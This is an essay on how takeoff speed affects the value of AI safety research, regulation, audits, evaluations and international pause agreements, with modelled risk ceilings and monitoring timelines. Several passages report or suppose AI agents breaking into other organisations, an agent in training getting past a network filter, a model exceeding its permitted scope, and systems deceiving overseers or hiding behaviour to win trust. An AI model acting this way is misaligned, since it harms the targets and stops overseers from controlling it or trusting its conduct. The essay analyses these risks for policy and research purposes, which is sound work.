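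The argument is valid, but its premise that failure is certain is very strong. If chalk gives the climber a real chance of reaching the top, refusing it could be the crueller choice. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that AI safety can succeed for long, because every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices. They add that near-perfect safety requires great precision, whereas a powerful system can do damage almost at random. These are reasons to think failure is likely rather than certain, and the case against giving the climber chalk weakens as the chance of success grows.

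They also discuss a case where focusing on the first disaster is a mistake. A terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first attack will be on the town and will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but obviously you should still save it. They reply that AI may be different, because an early disaster could frighten people into preventing a later one. That is possible, but anyone who withholds a safety measure for this reason accepts certain deaths now for the sake of a lesson people may not learn.

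If delaying the first AI disaster makes it worse, the added harm should be greater in a fast takeoff. Suppose a safety measure delays the disaster by two months. In that time, systems that double in capability every six months would become about a quarter more capable, while systems that double every month would become four times as capable. This is an inference, and it assumes that the measure only delays the disaster and has no other effect.

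### How takeoff speed may change *q*

None of these writers estimates *q*, so its link to takeoff speed is also an inference. In a fast takeoff with one clear leader, rivals may have no comparable system to release. That makes *q* low, and research that causes the leader to release its system is more likely to do harm. In a slow takeoff, several companies have time to reach the same level, and one of them will probably release if the others don't. *q* is then high, so research that makes any of their systems safer is more likely to help.

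The value of *q* depends on takeoff speed, but also on how close the companies are to each other and how long the leader holds back. A fast takeoff could begin with several companies level, as the top companies roughly are now, and *q* would stay high until one of them pulled away. A rival three months behind can't release the dangerous system this week but may well do so within the year.

Anthropic has in effect made its restraint depend on *q*. It promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until it can make a strong case that the risk is under control, or until it no longer has a significant lead. Without such a lead, it may go ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' systems pose similar risks. Anthropic's board must approve that decision, and the company must publish what it knows about its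 competitors' models and safeguards. A company that follows this policy may release the 15 percent system when *q* is high, with or without further research. The release-threshold argument therefore applies to such a company mainly when it has a clear lead.

Uneven adoption is a problem when rivals are close behind, because only then does a cautious company lose the lead by running extra tests. Research, by contrast, triggers a harmful release mostly when rivals are far behind. One harm can follow the other as the gap between companies changes, but the two are unlikely to be large at the same time.

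### Working inside the companies

Remmelt Ellen makes a wider case in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024), writing specifically about jobs at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He argues that safety researchers there can't keep up as engineers make models more complex and connect them to more of the outside world. He also argues that the researchers' results help the company sell its products or give colleagues ideas for new capabilities, and that managers under competitive pressure can move researchers to other work. He says visible safety work helps the company recruit idealists, lobby politicians and reassure customers, which is a form of safety-washing (presenting capability gains or empty procedures as progress in safety).

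Ellen had criticised 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, for advertising jobs at these companies. A member of its staff replied that working at one can be the best career step for some people, even in a role outside safety. Another commenter argued that if a worried researcher turns the job down, someone less skilled and less worried will take it, and the company will still use its safety team for publicity. Ellen answered that the effect would be larger if a whole community stopped recommending these jobs. Both points have some force, because one applicant's refusal may change little, but 80,000 Hours advises many people.

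Ellen wants insiders to expose wrongdoing but knew of none who had done so. Since then, Jacob Coxon has resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Early warnings from insiders would be more valuable in a fast takeoff, but insiders would have less time to persuade their colleagues.

### Whether binding rules would solve both problems

A law that made every company meet the same standard would address uneven adoption. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* ends with this remedy, in which regulators would enforce the methods that researchers develop, and fines would drive companies that evaded the checks out of the race. Rules could also correct the release threshold. If the law set the limit at 1 percent, the company in the example could not release its 9 percent system, and its rivals could not release the 15 percent one.

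A rule that didn't cover every rival could make matters worse. If it blocked the 9 percent system but let a foreign company release the 15 percent one, it would raise the risk whenever *q* was above 0.6. Anthropic therefore favours outside oversight of all the relevant developers and wants countries to harmonise their standards. Regulators also can't correct for a danger they don't understand, so Wei Dai's obscure problems would remain.

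Like a treaty, such rules would have to be in force before a fast takeoff began, though if one domestic company had a clear lead, its government would have only that company to restrain. The forum post favors moving money from technical research to policy work if donors cannot fund both. That could be a mistake if the research makes safety measures less burdensome. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by an Anthropic employee, reports that policymakers care enormously about whether a safety practice would slow the industry down, and that they can much more easily require something companies already do.

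## The case that a gradual takeoff leaves time for both kinds of work

If takeoff lasts for years, research and regulation are both more likely to work. Researchers can study systems almost as powerful as the ones they fear, and governments can replace rules that fail with better ones. People who hold this view disagree about much else. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think takeoff could be fast or slow and want people to push for a slow one. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that takeoff was more likely to be slow if it started soon. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change society over decades however quickly the laboratories advance, and they think drastic controls could make things much worse.

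### More time and more rivals

Safety researchers don't know what form advanced AI will take, so some of their work will turn out to be useless. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that in a slow takeoff researchers would have a much better idea of that form, which could make their work several times more valuable. They add that the danger would look imminent to many more people, and imagine public support at least as strong as support for work on climate change, and perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before. A slow takeoff would also leave more time for research in which each result has to build on the last.

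These guesses multiply, so if each hour of work is worth three times as much and people do a hundred times as many hours, the total is worth 300 times as much. The extra hours depend on the public noticing the danger and on new researchers having time to train, so a nine-month takeoff would probably allow only a small fraction of them.

A slow takeoff would also be more likely to leave several powerful systems in different hands, because the first developer would probably license copies and competitors would have time to catch up. Cotton-Barratt and Ord aren't sure this is good overall. It would keep the balance of power closer to today's, and the world would depend less on any one system. That would help in a treacherous turn, where an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. But with more rivals, one of them is more likely to release a dangerous system that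 the others are holding back.

Because Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer a slow takeoff, they reconsider neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. Some safety researchers oppose it because it would be hard to understand and control, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord agree that this would be bad in a fast takeoff. But an AI with opaque workings may also be less able to redesign itself. That would make a fast takeoff less likely, so they think people should perhaps prefer neuromorphic AI. This argument is less convincing now, because today's large neural networks are opaque too and companies still use them to speed up AI research. A model can write better training code without understanding its own internals.

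### Starting sooner to go slower

Altman wrote in 2023 that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was a takeoff that began soon and went slowly. Two outside writers who did not fully accept this view later reconstructed the case for it as charitably as they could. The case starts with developers' hope of using each generation of AI to make the next one safe, for example by having GPT-5 help align GPT-6. This is more likely to work if the new model is only a little stronger than the old one, as it would be in a gradual takeoff.

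Proponents also argue that an early takeoff is more likely to be slow. In 2023 only a handful of companies were at the frontier, all of them Western, and most said they took the risk seriously. They might agree to slow down together, whereas a larger group that included Chinese companies or careless newcomers might not. Training also needed so many chips that outsiders could easily see who was doing it.

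A slow takeoff that began late would be better still, because it would add years of preparation. The case for starting soon rests on the assumptions that the world probably can't have both a late start and a slow takeoff, and that time during takeoff is more useful than time before it. During takeoff, researchers can experiment on powerful systems, legislators are more likely to act because they can see the problems, and the public learns to cope with AI by using it. It may therefore be worth giving up some months before takeoff to gain fewer but more useful months during it.

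Suppose a month during takeoff is worth *v* months before it. Giving up *a* months beforehand to gain *b* months during takeoff is worthwhile if

*v × b > a.*

One commenter guessed that a pause today would make the opposite trade, gaining six months now and losing three later. If so, the pause is worthwhile only if *v* is less than 2. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's estimates would put *v* far above 2 for a takeoff of several years. It could be much lower in a takeoff of a few months, when a legislature or a new research team could do little with one more month.

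The last step in the argument is that people could survive a slow takeoff. This depends on AI assistants doing much of the alignment research before they become dangerous, and on that research being easier for people to check than to produce. It also depends on companies slowing down together if a test reveals a dangerous ability.

Some of the premises are less plausible now than when the case was first made. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, a November 2026 opinion column, notes that Chinese models have stayed only a few months behind the leading American ones, so an agreement among Western companies would now gain less time. Critics also objected from the start that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, and that no company can simply choose a slow takeoff.

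Another commenter assigned probabilities to the gamble. In a harsh world, where takeoff can be fast and alignment is hard, humanity has no chance of surviving if companies speed up and a 1 percent chance if they don't. In a gentler world, speeding up raises the chance of survival from 5 to 50 percent. If the two worlds are equally likely, humanity has a 25 percent chance if companies speed up and a 3 percent chance if they don't. But the commenter made up the tenfold gain, and the conclusion depends on it. If speeding up raised survival in the gentler world only from 5 to 7 percent, it would be the wrong choice once the harsh world was more than two-thirds likely.

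### Spare hardware

The main technical reason to think moving faster now would make takeoff slower later is hardware overhang, a stock of computing power much larger than AI developers are putting to good use. When someone finds a better method, they can apply it on a huge scale at once, and capability jumps.

In an online debate about OpenAI's plans, one participant imagined that investors ignored AI for 20 years while the price of computing halved every two or three years. After eight halvings, computing would be 256 times cheaper, and a project that now costs $7 trillion would cost about $27 billion. Someone would eventually try it, and progress that might have been spread over decades would happen suddenly. A long ban on large training runs could have the same effect if chipmakers carried on as before, because anyone who broke the ban could quickly build an AI much stronger than anyone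 else's.

If this is right, capability spillover can help. Suppose safety researchers discover a training method that also makes models more useful. Takeoff comes sooner, but companies apply the method to today's chips instead of a much larger stock later, so the jump in capabilities is smaller. Paul Christiano has defended his research on training models with human feedback partly on these grounds. The benefit shrinks if more useful models attract money for more chips. The discovery probably also has to come before takeoff, since a better method found halfway through a nine-month takeoff would shorten it.

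*Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* points out that the same reasoning counts against Altman's own plan to expand the supply of chips, because if a large stock of chips makes takeoff more dangerous, he was adding to the danger. One defender of the plan replied that companies would use each new chip immediately, so capability would climb steeply but wouldn't jump. Another argued that advancing every technology at once would leave fewer easy gains for the first AGI to exploit.

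A critic answered with two thought experiments. If a century of technical progress happened overnight, AGI would arrive tomorrow and takeoff would last a day. If everyone on Earth hibernated for 20 years, AGI would arrive 20 years later and takeoff would be no faster or slower than before. So bringing AGI closer doesn't in itself slow takeoff. It does so only if something still holds AI back, and many people in the debate thought that this was the supply of chips. If they are right, the overhang reasoning implies roughly the following:

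| Step | Start of takeoff | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Better training methods, with the same supply of chips | Sooner | Probably longer |
| Many more chip factories | Sooner | Probably shorter |
| A temporary ban on large training runs while chipmaking continues | Later | Probably shorter |
| A temporary halt to both AI research and chipmaking | Later | About the same |

Nobody has measured these inferred effects, but they suggest that a government that wants a slower takeoff should focus on chip production at least as much as on training runs.

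### AI as an ordinary technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a slow transition without anyone having to engineer it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later that year, explains that they use "normal" to mean that people control the technology and that its effects depend on how fast people take it up, rather than that it is mundane or predictable.

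After AI methods improve, companies still have to turn them into products, and customers have to change how they work. Electric generators brought factories little extra productivity for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines. Safety concerns slow adoption further. The American software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect an infection.

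This pattern was still visible in late 2026. Mint describes mainstream businesses adopting AI slowly even as unreleased models solve open problems in mathematics.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument would hold even if progress in the laboratory became arbitrarily fast, because it is about AI's effects on the world. It is weakest for harms that don't depend on wide adoption. They expect an organisation to trust a system with important decisions only after it has done well on minor ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before it controlled anything important. But a system that behaved well to win trust would pass those trials. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help people detect it.

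The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) acknowledges that attackers don't have to wait for AI to be widely adopted. The AI agents that hacked other companies from inside OpenAI in July 2026 didn't need any customer to adopt them. Slow adoption therefore protects jobs better than it protects against attacks or escapes.

Narayanan (2026) has since made the forecast more conditional. In the conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said that the framework holds unless and until the trend breaks, for instance if AI systems start to improve themselves. Commenting in September on Anthropic's figures for AI-led research, he predicted that even fully automating individual tasks would not break the trend. He noted that some companies already have AI write nearly all their code but ship software only moderately faster.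 People still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks, which slows progress but also keeps them in control. That control could break down if AI systems ran the whole research process themselves, so he thinks regulators should concentrate on this closed loop.

Other commentators disagree about how likely a break is. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each further unit of AI progress has taken more resources, and conclude that new ideas are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to improve at AI research as it has at mathematics. By his account, AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but has since solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics in 88 hours. However, AI researchers need chips to test most of their ideas, while mathematicians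 can check a proof without running an experiment.

### When controls are the danger

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast two strategies. Nonproliferation keeps powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Resilience prepares society to withstand harm wherever it starts, for example by fixing software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and protecting whistleblowers.

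They think nonproliferation would backfire if AI is a normal technology. With fewer companies in the market, many products would run on the same model, and one flaw would expose them all, much as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows. Hospitals and power companies could lose access to tools for finding weaknesses in their own systems, while determined attackers trained their own. Outside researchers would find it harder to study the most advanced models. The controls would also have to get stricter as training became cheaper, and governments might then regulate which research people could publish.

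Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that controls of this kind might be necessary to contain a superintelligence. They also accept that open models, which they favour for spreading power, could make a superintelligence harder to control. Each policy therefore helps in one future and does harm in the other, and they see little hope of a compromise.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject weighing outcomes by how likely each future is, as in the earlier example of the reporting rule, because there are no similar past events or reliable models from which to estimate the probabilities. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Early-warning systems and more technical expertise in government would meet that standard. Promoting open models would not, yet Narayanan and Kapoor recommend doing so cautiously for now and being ready to change course. This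 is reasonable in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one there may be no time to change course, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

In their May 2026 essay, they worry most about government actions that restrict people before any harm has occurred, fall on companies that make a tool instead of criminals who misuse it, and bypass the normal lawmaking process. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The export controls on Anthropic's models were in force by late June 2026.

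Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nonproliferation can delay rivals by a few months at most. A delay that short would matter little in a ten-year takeoff, but in a nine-month takeoff a leading company might need those months to finish making its system safe, so even an imperfect control could be worth its drawbacks.

Resilience also takes time to build because many agencies, legislatures and businesses have to act, and governments may not use the time a slow takeoff gives them. The two authors say the US federal government is bad at building resilience and had taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides support.

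### How a slow takeoff could go wrong

In a longer takeoff, competition lasts longer, AI becomes profitable earlier, and more companies and governments join the race. In one discussion, a participant supposed that safe systems cost 10 percent more to build. The heads of a few small laboratories might agree to pay that, but a trillion-dollar company would probably need a lot of public pressure. Another participant replied that a slow takeoff also allows small accidents, which would frighten customers and regulators into demanding more care.

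Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly optimistic that regulation can restrain an AI race. Competition once made steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants dangerous, and regulators dealt with this by making companies bear the cost of their own carelessness. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that the cautious Waymo pulled ahead of Cruise in self-driving cars, partly because Cruise lost its licence. Regulation has worked less well for social media, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. Regulation may therefore restrain an AI race where accidents are easy to trace, provided that companies don't use the extra years of a gradual takeoff to gain influence over their regulators.

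A slow takeoff can also lead people to accept many small risks that they would refuse as a single large one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers reach superhuman AI through 50 releases, each with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or nearly 40 percent. A single leap with a 20 percent risk would be safer, but far more people would object to it. Before the first atomic explosion, physicists checked whether it could ignite the atmosphere, and scientists later checked the particle collider at CERN for similar dangers. Both projects had an obvious point at which to assess the risk, but a series of 50 similar releases doesn't, so developers may never add up the total. Small steps do make each new system easier to predict, so the risk per release might be far below 1 percent. At 0.2 percent, the total would be under 10 percent.

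As in the OpenSoft story, every release that goes well makes the next warning sound alarmist, and this effect could build up over a decade in a way it couldn't over nine months. By then, businesses and public services may depend so heavily on AI that governments won't halt it even if they want to.

A slow takeoff might also change the world so much that today's preparations no longer suit it. If AI can do most office work several years before it becomes superhuman, mass unemployment could bring political unrest, and a regulator set up now might not survive in a useful form. Technical work could also become outdated if AI systems change greatly during takeoff. General research and experienced people would then keep more of their value than detailed plans, which would lose much of theirs before anyone needed them.

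## Whether laws, audits and evaluations keep pace with AI development

People who distrust institutional safeguards usually start by arguing that legislators, auditors and testers act more slowly than AI changes. The timing of events in 2026 supports this for new laws and some of the best-known tests, but much less for decisions that a company's managers, or officials with existing powers, can make on their own.

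### When the new laws start

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, the most powerful AI models, trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's law has been in force since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits.

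Those audits are still more than a year away. Illinois's disclosure and whistleblower rules start in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that large developers don't need a published safety framework or an audit until 1 January 2028. Because the audit is annual, the first reports might not appear until late that year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as sent to the governor, gives state officials until January 2029 to publish their first report on safety incidents. It requires auditors to check only whether a company has complied with its framework and the disclosure rules, so a company with an inadequate framework could still pass.

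New York has used the waiting time to prepare. Its officials opened a registration portal on 10 November, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, as Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports. A new state research centre will test advanced systems and help review companies' frameworks. From January, large developers must also send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). These summaries could matter a great deal in a takeoff, because a company might use a model for research long before releasing it.

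The European Union has postponed some of its AI rules, but not its oversight of general-purpose models. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that helps decide who gets a job, were due to start in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) explains that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Since August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to demand documents about general-purpose models, test the models itself and order companies to restrict or withdraw them. The postponement therefore mostly affects uses of AI that have little to do with takeoff.

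### How long outsiders wait to hear of an accident

Even a regulator with strong powers can't respond to an accident it hasn't heard about. OpenAI told the Australian government about the June 2026 Medicare portal breach 84 days after it happened. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some as far back as April, according to an Anadolu Agency report that month.

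Developers themselves may also take time to notice an accident. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

New York and Illinois will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California allows 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Three days is far shorter than 84, but in both New York and Illinois the countdown starts only when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened, so the deadline does not make detection any faster.

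The Illinois definition of an incident would also leave out many break-ins. If a model escapes its developer's control but nobody is hurt and the damage stays below a billion dollars, the developer generally has to report it only if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it and have materially raised the risk of catastrophe. A breach like the Medicare one might not qualify. If it did, Illinois officials could pass the report to other state bodies or the federal government, but the act exempts the report from freedom-of-information requests and has no provision for telling a foreign government.

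### The delays compared with takeoff

The table shows how much of a takeoff each delay would use up if the delay and the takeoff started on the same day. It includes METR's 11-week investigation inside Anthropic because few recent examples show how long a thorough outside inquiry takes.

| Delay | Length | Share of a 9-month takeoff | Share of an 18-month takeoff | Share of a 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
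| Incident report, New York or Illinois | 3 days | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Incident report, California | 15 days | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| METR's investigation inside Anthropic | 11 weeks | 28% | 14% | 7% |
| OpenAI's notice to Australia | 84 days | 31% | 15% | 8% |
| RAISE Act, final signature to start | 9 months | 102% | 51% | 26% |
| Illinois, signature to first audit duty | 18 months | 199% | 99% | 50% |
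| EU, AI Act to powers over general-purpose models | 24 months | 267% | 133% | 67% |
| Illinois, signature to first state report | 30 months | 332% | 166% | 83% |
| EU, AI Act to main high-risk duties | 40 months | 444% | 222% | 111% |

The table's rows for laws apply to a legislature that acts only once takeoff has begun. Laws that have already passed would take effect sooner. If takeoff had begun on 1 December 2026, New York's rules would apply after one month. Illinois's audit duty would begin after 13 months, too late for a 9-month takeoff but with 5 months left of an 18-month one. The main European high-risk duties would begin after 12 months. If takeoff began in 2029 instead, every duty in the table would already apply, regardless of takeoff speed.

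Counting months can still make the rules look more timely than they are, because most of the danger may come at the end. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works through an 18-month takeoff in which AI systems cover the upper half of the capability range in the last 3 months, when three-quarters of the danger also falls. A company that reported to New York in month 15 would owe its next quarterly summary just as takeoff ended. These figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements and Gan's assumptions, not measurements. But in any takeoff that keeps speeding up, AI systems will change more in the last reporting period than in the first.

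### Tests that models outgrow

Testers have a similar problem. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In its May 2026 update, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It had already put an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at at least 16 hours. Above that point, the tests can show that a model is very capable, but not how much more capable it is than the previous one.

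Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute both estimate that time horizons have recently doubled about every four months. The Illinois audit duty begins 18 months after the governor signed the law. At that rate, time horizons would double 4.5 times over those 18 months, making them roughly 23 times longer. A time horizon of 16 hours of skilled work would grow to about 360 hours, or nine 40-hour weeks.

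That calculation assumes a steady trend, and progress in a takeoff would presumably be faster. But METR's data for 2019 to 2025 showed a doubling time of about seven months, which would make tasks only 6 times longer. Naam's evidence that AI has progressed more slowly on real research tasks is another reason for caution.

Longer tasks also take longer to turn into tests. If METR pays people to do each task and times them, a 360-hour task takes nine weeks of full-time work before METR can use it. Several people can work on different tasks at once, but that doesn't make any one task finish much sooner. Nine weeks is about a quarter of a 9-month takeoff and 6 percent of a 36-month one. Testers could avoid some of this delay by checking for particular dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a well-defended network, because that doesn't require a precise measure of general capability.

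### How quickly people acted in 2026

Developers reacted much faster than legislators. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic halted some outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

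OpenAI acted again in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that on September 20 an agent in training got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. Within five days, by its account, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, which would mean OpenAI took much longer to react. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted scope in tests.

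These pauses show that a company can stop dangerous work in days or weeks once its managers know about a problem and want to stop. They are weaker evidence about institutions, since no law required them and the companies decided when to end them. Each pause also followed an incident that someone had noticed, so a model that successfully hid its behaviour would not have triggered a pause.

Governments can be quick too when they already have the authority, as the export controls on Anthropic's models showed. The European Commission can already demand a developer's documents without a new law. State regulators will soon receive information quickly, but they may have less leverage. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so even the higher fine is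 less than 0.6 percent of their annual sales, and a company in a race might decide to pay it.

### Putting evaluators inside the company

Developers could shorten the delays by having outside evaluators work inside the company all year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed that month, also includes outside auditors.

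Evaluators already working inside an AI company don't have to negotiate access after an accident or wait for a quarterly summary, and they may see a dangerous model while only the company's staff are using it. But they still need time to understand what they see. METR's investigation took 11 weeks even from inside Anthropic, and the company's redactions meant outsiders could check little of it. In a fast takeoff, evaluators who can warn the public, or a regulator who can order a halt, would make more difference than evaluators who can only report to management.

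### Limits that follow the danger

A rule can also depend on danger instead of dates. The AI Futures Project has suggested that outside assessors estimate each company's monthly chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that the government cap it at, for example, 1 percent. A company near the cap would have to slow down or make its systems safer. If takeoff were fast, the cap would constrain companies sooner, without anyone having to amend the rule.

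Governments also worry about falling behind a rival country, so Gan adds a second promise that no capability milestone will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. The limit is 12 months because a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped. He then asks whether a regulator can keep both promises without knowing how well safety research works.

The monthly danger, or hazard, in his model is

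*hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S).*

Here *h* is the danger of having a model of the current capability in use, *k* is the danger added by each unit of progress, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Slowing down reduces the second danger each month but not the first, so safety knowledge has to do the rest. In the 18-month scenario, the sums run as follows:

- Without any safety knowledge, the final model has a hazard of 2.82 a month just from being in use. At that constant rate, a catastrophe would be about 94 percent likely within a month.
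- The ceiling, for three companies together, is 0.0492 a month. Safety research therefore has to reduce the danger about 57-fold, which takes 5.8 halvings.
- If a company puts all its computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so it needs at least 17.2 months.
- The two promises allow 30 months, the 18 of the original takeoff plus 12 of delay.

A company therefore cannot keep both promises unless safety research is at least 57 percent (17.2 ÷ 30) as productive as the scenario assumes. The real minimum may be higher, because a company that put all its resources into safety for the whole period would never build the final model.

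Gan finds a plan that works if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed figure. The company spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development schedule a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the company can keep to that schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. At that minimum productivity, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed under the scenario's original assumptions. But customers would get no AI services for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise have had over five years. If productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of the assumed figure, Gan can't say whether any plan would work.

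The promises are easier to keep when takeoff is slower. With a 36-month takeoff, the two thresholds fall to 50 and 59 percent, although the loss to customers rises to 43 percent because they wait 48 months. For a 9-month takeoff, a rough calculation that leaves everything else unchanged allows 21 months and requires productivity of 82 percent. That estimate is probably too high, because the same method overstates the effect of takeoff speed in the 36-month case, where it gives 36 percent and Gan's full recalculation gives 50.

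Enforcing the ceiling also requires assessors who can measure the hazard, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. At full speed, the hazard in the 18-month scenario passes the ceiling in month 13 and grows about 24-fold by the end. If assessors took two months over each estimate, the hazard would on average have nearly quadrupled by the time they finished. Even with perfect enforcement, companies that stayed exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, though Gan's plan stays well below the ceiling for most of that time.

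### When a late order does harm

A regulator who acts late can do worse than one who never acts. Gan turns his trade-off between learning and exposure into a value for each month of pause:

*value of a month = (safety knowledge gained × danger still ahead) − danger of standing still.*

A pause at the start of the 18-month takeoff reduces cumulative hazard by about 0.117 (0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002). Later pauses help less because the existing systems are more dangerous and there is less future danger for the research to reduce. Just before month 16, pausing starts to do more harm than good. That point comes at nearly month 17 if the company moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety during the pause, and before month 15 if it gives all its computing power to customers.

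So the same order to stop could reduce the risk in month 10 and raise it in month 17. This may be the clearest case in which institutional delay alone makes a helpful measure harmful. But it relies on three assumptions. Gan assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does. If the danger continued, a late pause would have more of it left to reduce. He also assumes here that the company resumes at the same pace, and that safety research is no more productive on stronger models. In a variant where the productivity of safety research triples during takeoff and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time to start a 12-month pause is month 9.

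Gan also considers what happens if safety research achieves nothing. Fixed minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because companies would take longer to pass through each dangerous stage. Making companies do their research with models 21 months old would raise it by 16.8 points.

### Catching a country that cheats

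An international pause depends on how quickly each country can discover that the other has broken it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If both stop and the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to detect this and restart its own programme before the follower catches up.

If a secret programme starts on the first day of the pause, the leader has 12 months to detect it. But both countries keep adding chips, so a programme that starts later will advance faster. The leader would have 8.6 months to detect one that starts after a year, and only 5.7 months for one that starts after two, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed. Inspectors who needed ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

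Monitoring also has to be worth its cost to both governments. On Gan's illustrative figures, they will keep paying for it only while the leader has at least 6.9 months to respond to cheating, which is true until month 18.9 of the pause. If the leader needs a month to restart its programme after detecting cheating, the agreement holds only until month 14.8, and if it needs two months, until month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent any agreement.

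This requires surprisingly little monitoring. At the start, inspectors need only about a one-in-three chance of catching a secret programme in time, because Gan assumes that a cheater that is caught would lose most of what it hoped to gain. That chance makes cheating unattractive, but the pause still isn't safe, since a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. The agreement is also much harder to sustain between close rivals. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for an agreement to start at the standard cost of monitoring.

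Without an agreement, a strict domestic rule can make catastrophe more likely. When the follower races, the risk ceiling lowers the danger from the leader's own systems but raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end of takeoff, when the follower can catch up and build equally dangerous systems with less safety knowledge. This result assumes the danger ends once either country completes its takeoff.

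The harm from late institutions probably grows as takeoff gets faster. For laws, audits and tests, this is an inference from their dates and from how quickly AI has improved. For risk ceilings, there is a direct comparison, though only within Gan's model, where an 18-month takeoff is harder to regulate than a 36-month one. Treaty monitoring is an exception, because the length of takeoff hardly changes how long an agreement lasts in the same model. Doubling computing power every 3 months instead of every 6 does shorten the agreement, from 18.9 months to 10.9.

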